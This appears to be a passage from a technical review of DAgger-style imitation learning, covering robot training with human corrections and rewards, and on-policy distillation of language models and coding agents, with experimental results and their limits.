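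Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It reached a 100 per cent success rate after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computing. It reached 95 per cent on a cloth-unfolding task after seven rounds. These results show that the timing of human interventions can be good enough to learn from, but only the simulations separate the effect of timing from that of the corrections.

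### Rewards for finished tasks

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined takeovers with a reward for completing the task. They started with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then trained it further on its own attempts at making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry, each of which people marked as a success or a failure.

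Their method, RECAP, trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The advantage of an action is then

predicted steps remaining now − predicted steps remaining 50 steps later − 50.

If the prediction falls from 500 to 430, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. RECAP labels actions "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions from the images, the instruction and this label. When it runs, it receives the label "positive". It can therefore learn from its failed attempts without repeating them. RECAP always labels human corrections "positive", assuming that the person knew what to do.

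Adding this practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso data contained 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections, and the varied laundry data contained 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections. The comparisons did not include versions without the corrections, so the results don't show how much each kind of data contributed.

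The evidence for the reward alone comes from folding T-shirts and shorts. Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts increased completions per hour by 50 per cent, and the success rate was above 90 per cent after the first round. Two other ways of using the rewards did far worse on the same data, so the result depends on the training method as well as the practice.

In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning from rewards alone, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The test with T-shirts and shorts is therefore better evidence.

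According to the researchers, a person's corrections can show the robot how to get out of trouble or try something it would not have found by itself, but interrupting the robot is disruptive and does little to make a movement faster. As the robot approached the operator's own speed at folding T-shirts, useful corrections became hard to give, but the reward still distinguished faster attempts from slower ones.

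### Operating costs and retraining

The survey *Physical AI* points out that attempts on real robots use up time, equipment and energy, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Somebody then has to reset the scene. In the RECAP experiments, people also had to judge the outcomes and supervise some of the attempts.

Even one task can require many hours of robot time. Each of two rounds of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, a round would take 160 hours of robot time, or about 53 hours for each of three robots, not counting resets. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

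After collecting data, engineers must decide what to train and which data to use. For the quadrotor, fitting a linear policy to all the data in every round took little computation. Large networks take longer to train, and repeated updates can make them drift. Amin and colleagues therefore restarted from the general pretrained model in every round and trained it on all the data collected for the task so far. Su and colleagues continued training between rounds, then trained the final policy on the data from all of them. Both approaches require engineers to store the old data and train on it again. The residual method avoids retraining the large network, but it depends on the original policy being reasonably good. Xu and colleagues recommend waiting until the original policy succeeds at least 10 to 20 per cent of the time before using the method.

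Training on new data can also erase existing skills. The fine-tuned book policy's success rate fell from 40 to 10 per cent on the same task. DeMaVLA showed little sign of such a loss. After training on four garments, it folded shirts in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 20 of 20 for a version trained only on shirts. RECAP trained a separate specialist for each task, and the main tests measured each specialist only on its own task, so they don't show how many of the general model's other skills survived.

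### Separating new states from other changes

Physical tests provide good evidence that a whole system works and help show how it still fails. A robot trained with RECAP made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs expose the robots to spilled coffee, worn parts and odd garments, which a simulator may leave out.

DAgger's central claim is that labels are more useful when they come from states the learner reaches. To test this on a robot, researchers would have to change only the states the labels come from. In practice, other things usually change too. The quadrotor had more data in each round, the book-flipping robot gained force sensing, DeMaVLA had different pretraining from the model it was compared with, and RECAP added rewards.

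Xu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. Besides nudges and takeovers, they collected 50 new demonstrations that started from situations where the original policy was likely to fail. Nudges with the force-sensing residual policy beat every other combination, including those trained on the new demonstrations. But the states were not the only difference, because in the new demonstrations the person chose the whole movement instead of adjusting the robot's. This can matter a lot, as the comparison with takeovers shows. Nudges and takeovers both began in states that the original policy had reached, but nudges led to success rates 45 points higher on books and 30 points higher on belts.

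A more direct experiment would take two copies of a policy, give one ten hours of corrections and the other ten hours of demonstrations, then retrain both in the same way. It would also need more than the usual 20 trials per policy. If both policies had a true success rate of 85 per cent, their results over 20 trials each would still differ by four or more successes in about 12 per cent of comparisons.

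## Language models trained on their own outputs with a teacher's labels

Robot experiments rarely change which states get labeled while keeping everything else the same. This comparison is much easier with language models because a computer can produce thousands of rollouts at once, a bad rollout damages nothing, and a larger model can label every step.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, describe this as an imitation learning problem. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The learner is a small model, the student, and the expert is a larger one, the teacher. For software agents, which run commands and read the results, an action can instead be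 a whole turn, such as a command and the reasoning behind it.

The teacher labels each position in the student's answer with a probability for every possible next token. It can label a 1,000-token answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing an answer of that length, because a model has to produce tokens one after another.

Relabelling is useful only if the teacher can continue the student's partial output better than the student can. Lin and colleagues checked this by letting a small recurrent network, the student, begin translations and a larger Transformer, the teacher, finish them. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, the student scored 28.6 alone and the teacher 33.8. The combined translations scored 31.4, so the teacher made up a little over half of the difference.

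### Scheduled sampling keeps the old labels

Text generation is subject to a form of covariate shift called exposure bias. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct previous ones, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to correct this without a teacher. At each position in a training sentence, the model receives the correct previous token with probability ε and otherwise receives one it generated. The value of ε starts near 1 and falls during training, much like DAgger's mixing probability.

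Scheduled sampling takes its labels from the reference text, not from a teacher. Suppose the reference translation is "She left on Monday" and the model starts with "On". A teacher would label the next word "Monday", but scheduled sampling uses the second word of the reference, "left", so it trains the model to write "On left".

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this can lead to the wrong model even with unlimited data. His argument needs only two symbols. Suppose the training data consist of "good morning" and "thank you", in equal numbers. When the model sees the correct first word, the second word follows with certainty. When it sees a first word that it generated, the label comes from a sentence that may have started differently, so "morning" and "you" are equally likely. If the model already generates the two first words equally often, the best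 prediction for "morning" after "good" is therefore

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.5.

At ε = 0.5 this is 0.75, so a quarter of the model's phrases would be "good you" or "thank morning". At ε = 0 the model's second word does not depend on the first.

Scheduled sampling nevertheless raised BLEU on image captions from 28.8 to 30.6 and helped Bengio and colleagues win a 2015 captioning competition. A model that always saw its own tokens during training scored only 11.2. Huszár suspects that training in the successful version ended before the model reached the wrong solution. Feeding in random words instead of the model's own also raised BLEU, to 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from making training harder.

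The original labels can be reused when the right answer doesn't depend on the model's earlier guesses, as in the 2011 handwriting recognition experiment. In translation, the right next word depends on the words the model has already produced, so the teacher has to supply a new label.

ImitKD, a method by Lin and colleagues, trains a student language model on a teacher model's next-token choices at every position in a text. It replaces some of the training texts with ones the student has written, increasing their share over time. It uses each batch for one small update and then discards it, so the dataset doesn't grow as it does in DAgger. The students scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation than students trained without a teacher, and ran up to 14 times as fast as the teacher.

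### Forward and reverse KL divergence

ImitKD is an early form of on-policy distillation, which repeats the following loop:

```
repeat:
    the student writes answers to a batch of prompts
    the teacher computes its next-token probabilities
        at every position in those answers
    update the student to bring its probabilities
        closer to the teacher's
    discard the batch
```

"Closer" usually refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), then

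- forward KL is the sum over all tokens of p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v));
- reverse KL is the sum over all tokens of q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v)).

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares a student that gives the two tokens about equal probability with one that almost never chooses B.

| Student's probabilities for A and B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
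|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Forward KL is about equally high for the two students, because it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might choose. Reverse KL is lower for the second student, whose choices nearly always have high probability under the teacher.

The choice between forward and reverse KL has more effect when the student can't match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the student can't distinguish between two equally common situations. In the first, the teacher gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. In the second, it gives A 0.999, because B would be a mistake. Minimising forward KL makes the student average the teacher's probabilities, so it chooses B 25 per cent of the time in both situations. Minimising reverse KL reduces this to 3 per cent, so the student seldom makes the mistake in the second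 situation but also seldom chooses B in the first, where it is a good option.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduces GKD, a method that lets the user choose what fraction of the training texts the student writes and which divergence to minimise. The options include several divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL. The experiments used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. The students had already been through ordinary supervised training, so that their text was good enough for the teacher to label usefully.

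Training entirely on the student's own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. The best divergence depended on the task. Moving from forward to reverse KL made the summaries less varied but often better, especially when the student sampled its words at random instead of choosing the most likely ones.

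### When on-policy distillation is DAgger

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation has an expert label the states the learner reaches. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that whether the two methods are the same depends on the divergence used in distillation.

Training with forward KL gives, on average, the same update at each position as sampling the next token from the teacher and training the student to predict it. If the student wrote the text, this collects and labels data the way DAgger does. The main difference from the original algorithm is that this method discards old batches and makes small updates instead of retraining on all the data collected so far.

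With reverse KL, the update is, on average, the one that reinforcement learning would make if the student picked a token v and received the reward

ln p(v) − ln q(v).

In the two-token example, a student that gives A and B equal probability would receive a reward of 0.59 for choosing A and −1.61 for choosing B. The teacher scores the student's choice but doesn't replace it. Like DAgger, this version trains on states the student reaches, but its training signal resembles reinforcement learning with a reward at every token. If an implementation scores only the tokens the student samples, it doesn't directly encourage the student to use tokens it never samples.

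Zhao and colleagues also compared all four combinations of text source and divergence on mathematics problems. Each student had 600 million parameters and received 1,000 updates on answers of up to either 128 or 4,096 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, for students trained with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The last column gives the average length of the answers after training with the 4,096-token limit. The test cut answers off at 8,192 tokens.

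| Who wrote the text | Divergence | Closest relative | Accuracy, 128 tokens | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | Behaviour cloning | 37.7% | 42.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher | Reverse | Offline reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 43.5% | 7,951 |
| Student | Forward | DAgger | 34.3% | 46.4% | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse | Online reinforcement learning | 42.7% | 47.4% | 8,189 |

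The first and third rows differ only in whether the student wrote the training text, as do the second and fourth. With short training texts, using the student's own text gave no consistent advantage. With long ones, it improved scores by about 4 points for either divergence, as expected if errors compound. The average gain with long texts was 3.6 points across all four test sets and both teachers.

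The comparison holds the number of updates constant, but not the amount of computation. A fixed set of teacher-written answers has to be written and scored only once. In a test with 128-token answers and reverse KL, students trained on stored text reached 38 to 40 per cent accuracy with substantially less computation than students that kept writing new text.

Reverse KL gave higher accuracy in every pair of rows, but with long training texts the student's answers almost always ran to the length limit. The student's choices also became so predictable that later training suffered. When Zhao and colleagues trained the students further with reinforcement learning, the one in the last row fell from about 45 to 36 per cent on MATH500, while the DAgger-like one rose from about 40 to 45. A mixture of the two divergences, weighted towards forward KL, kept most of the accuracy and stopped the answers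 from growing. So did training on short answers first and lengthening them only while the student's choices remained varied enough.

The combination of student text and forward KL predates the work of Zhao and colleagues, who say it had not been studied systematically. ImitKD used an equivalent loss, and Agarwal and colleagues reported results with the combination for summarisation and arithmetic.

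### Costs and use in recent models

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines that names DAgger as an inspiration, uses reverse KL. Its method replaces the reward in existing reinforcement learning software with the teacher's score for each token. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show where a mistake occurred, whereas the teacher's scores differ from token to token.

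The developers behind Qwen3, a family of open models, reported that reinforcement learning raised a student's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the same student's score from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours.

Thinking Machines then ran its own comparison of on-policy distillation with behaviour cloning. A student with 8 billion parameters, already trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers, scored 60 per cent. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70 per cent. The company estimated that cloning would need about 2 million answers to reach the same score, and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the computation used to write the answers is included. It did not train on 2 million answers, so these ratios are extrapolated from the trend up to 400,000.

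The savings over reinforcement learning also depend on already having a good teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines improved a model with 70 updates of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. This saving applies only to passing on the ability, since the teacher first had to learn it by reinforcement learning.

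The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18 to 36 per cent, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. On-policy distillation from the original model then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83 per cent and raised the document score to 41 per cent.

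Several developers of open models now use the method. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, MiMo-V2 and DeepSeek-V4 as models that used it as a core part of later training. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to an earlier stage, in which a general model is trained on a large collection of specialised text. The student model writes continuations from selected points in mathematical documents, and a teacher model scores them. This improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's results on two mathematics tests, whereas ordinary training on text from the same collection made them worse.

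### DAgger for software agents

An agent that fixes bugs has to search files for the fault, edit the code and submit the result, which can take dozens of turns. If it opens the wrong file early, everything it reads afterwards may be unlike the teacher's recordings. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies DAgger to this problem at the level of turns.

At every turn, either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to act. Either way, the teacher labels the turn with its own reasoning and command, and the student learns to reproduce this text token by token. The method needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so it could also use commercial models as teachers when their probabilities aren't available.

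The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. Each of five rounds collected up to 512 new rollouts, discarded those in which the agent submitted no valid solution, and trained on the rest.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of open-source software. Of these, 466 worked in the researchers' setup. The table gives the percentage solved.

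| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 points for the larger. These results compare ways of training small models, and the scores are well short of the state of the art. The same paper lists a 32-billion-parameter system that solved 36.6 per cent.

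A gap of 3.9 points is about 18 problems. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.9 points, so either gap alone could be due to chance. The two gaps together are stronger evidence because both students show the same pattern. DAgger also led on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, although by only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

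Li and colleagues name the "student starts, teacher finishes" method after AggreVaTe, which has the same order of control. Unlike AggreVaTe, the method trains the student on the teacher's actions and doesn't estimate each action's cost-to-go.

The methods used different amounts of data. Cloning used only the 684 teacher rollouts that passed the tests, while DAgger collected up to 2,560 rollouts and didn't require them to succeed. Reinforcement learning used 293 tasks. A separate comparison gave DAgger and cloning equal numbers of training samples. At the largest sample budget, the smaller student solved 26 per cent of a 100-problem subset with DAgger and 19 per cent with cloning, so the extra data doesn't explain all of DAgger's lead.

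Li and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They had the smaller student attempt 100 tasks alone and calculated its reverse KL divergence from the teacher along the way. With cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126, even though the student was still learning from the teacher's recordings. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

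During training, the teacher's share of the turns started at 100 per cent, fell by 20 points per round and stopped at 60 per cent, so no round used the student alone. Even in the last round, the chance that the student would take all of the next five turns was about 1 per cent. The 2011 guarantee requires the expert's share to shrink towards zero, so it would not cover this schedule even if the other assumptions held.

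The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels on purely student-driven rollouts are best. On-policy distillation used such rollouts and did worse than DAgger, but it also used reverse KL, whereas DAgger trained on the teacher's own text. Training on student-only rollouts with DAgger's labels would separate the two effects. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to early training, when a weak student working alone often makes no progress and the teacher has to label many unproductive turns. After about 3,000 samples, DAgger had reached 20 per cent on the 100-problem subset, compared with 13 per cent for on-policy distillation.

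### Labels on text the teacher would never write

A teacher model predicts how a text is likely to continue, so if the text already contains a mistake, the predicted continuation may be wrong too. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that start the mistaken line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is likely given the preceding text.

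In that case, the labels are still useful because they penalize the student where its reasoning went wrong. They are less useful if the student has written "Final answer: 5" ten times in a row, because the teacher may well rate an eleventh as the most likely continuation and so give the student little reason to stop. The policy that drove off the cliff avoided most of its penalty in the same way. The problem is even worse with the noisy teacher in the adding task described earlier, because its labels became random after the first wrong total.

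Repeated rounds of training can make this worse. If repetition is penalised only lightly, the student will repeat itself again in the next round, and the teacher will again label text that it would rarely produce. Chen and colleagues tested for this effect by having the teacher complete two unfinished answers to the same question, one begun by the student and one by the teacher. A separate model then scored the reasoning in both. The student's beginnings led to clearly worse completions increasingly often as training went on, reaching about 24 per cent of questions by the end.

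Their remedy, MPOPD, changes who writes the training text. It draws each token from a mixture in which the probability of v is proportional to

q(v)^(1−η) × p(v)^η,

where q is the student's probability, p is the teacher's and η sets the teacher's influence. With η = 0 the student writes alone, and the best of the values tested was 0.2.

DAgger's random switching leaves tokens that the teacher would almost never choose more likely than MPOPD's mixture does. Suppose the student gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but the teacher gives B only 0.0001. If the teacher picked the next token 20 per cent of the time, B would still appear with probability 0.40. In MPOPD's mixture with η = 0.2, its probability is 0.14. The mixture mostly preserves the student's preferences, except for tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability.

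Running both models for every token would be slow, so MPOPD trains a third model to imitate the mixture and generate the text. The student's updates correct for the text coming from another model.

On eight sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 28.5 per cent with ordinary on-policy distillation and 35.4 per cent with MPOPD. With MPOPD, its answers were 41 per cent shorter and training took about 13 per cent longer. Giving ordinary distillation twice as many updates per batch raised its score by only 0.1 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the gain from MPOPD was 1.5 points.

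Part of the larger gain comes from a weak baseline, because almost every answer from the ordinary student hit the length limit. VETO, another method in the comparison, is a better baseline for measuring the value of changing the text. It trains the student's probabilities to match the same kind of mixture, but the student writes the text alone. The larger student scored 31.1 per cent with VETO, and its answers were almost as short as with MPOPD. It scored 4.3 points higher with MPOPD, which suggests that choosing better states helps even when a method has already dealt with excessive length.

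Like the agent experiment, this result supports keeping the teacher involved in data collection throughout training. DAgger mixes in the expert to avoid wasted labels. With language models, mixing in the teacher can also avoid poor labels.

### Teachers with little to add

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for successful distillation. The student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities beyond those the student encountered in training, rather than just a higher test score.

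Self-distillation tests the second condition because it uses no stronger model. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the solution, like the robot teachers with a full view of the simulator. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that self-distillation helped only in narrow circumstances. For three Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering, it lowered average accuracy on competition problems from 53.5 to 50.7 per cent and made the answers 18 per cent longer.

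Accuracy rose to 56.2 per cent when the student generated its training text without extended reasoning and the teacher, given the solution, scored that text in reasoning mode. Accuracy still reached 55.4 per cent when the teacher wasn't given the solution, so most of the gain came from the teacher's style of reasoning rather than from the solution.

The experiments also fit the idea that the teacher's labels get worse as the student's text drifts. Training on the first 256 tokens of each answer worked better than training on the last 256 tokens of answers up to 1,024 tokens long. Performance generally declined with more training. The initial difference between student and teacher didn't predict whether a model would improve.

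A teacher weaker than the student can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a student that solved 56.7 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems and a smaller teacher that solved 51.3 per cent. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50 per cent.

They got a better result by copying only what the teacher had learned from reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the teacher with its own earlier version and rewards each token the student considers by

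ln p_after(v) − ln p_before(v).

If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.2 before reinforcement learning and 0.4 afterwards, the reward is 0.69, even if the student already gives that token a probability of 0.6. A penalty keeps the student from moving too far from its starting point. With this reward, the same student's score rose to 63.1 per cent.

Another student, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved its score from 48.3 to 58.3 per cent in about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, or about 32 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues compare this with a project that reached a similar score by training the same model with reinforcement learning for at least a week on 32 GPUs, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours. The student's total leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced its teacher.
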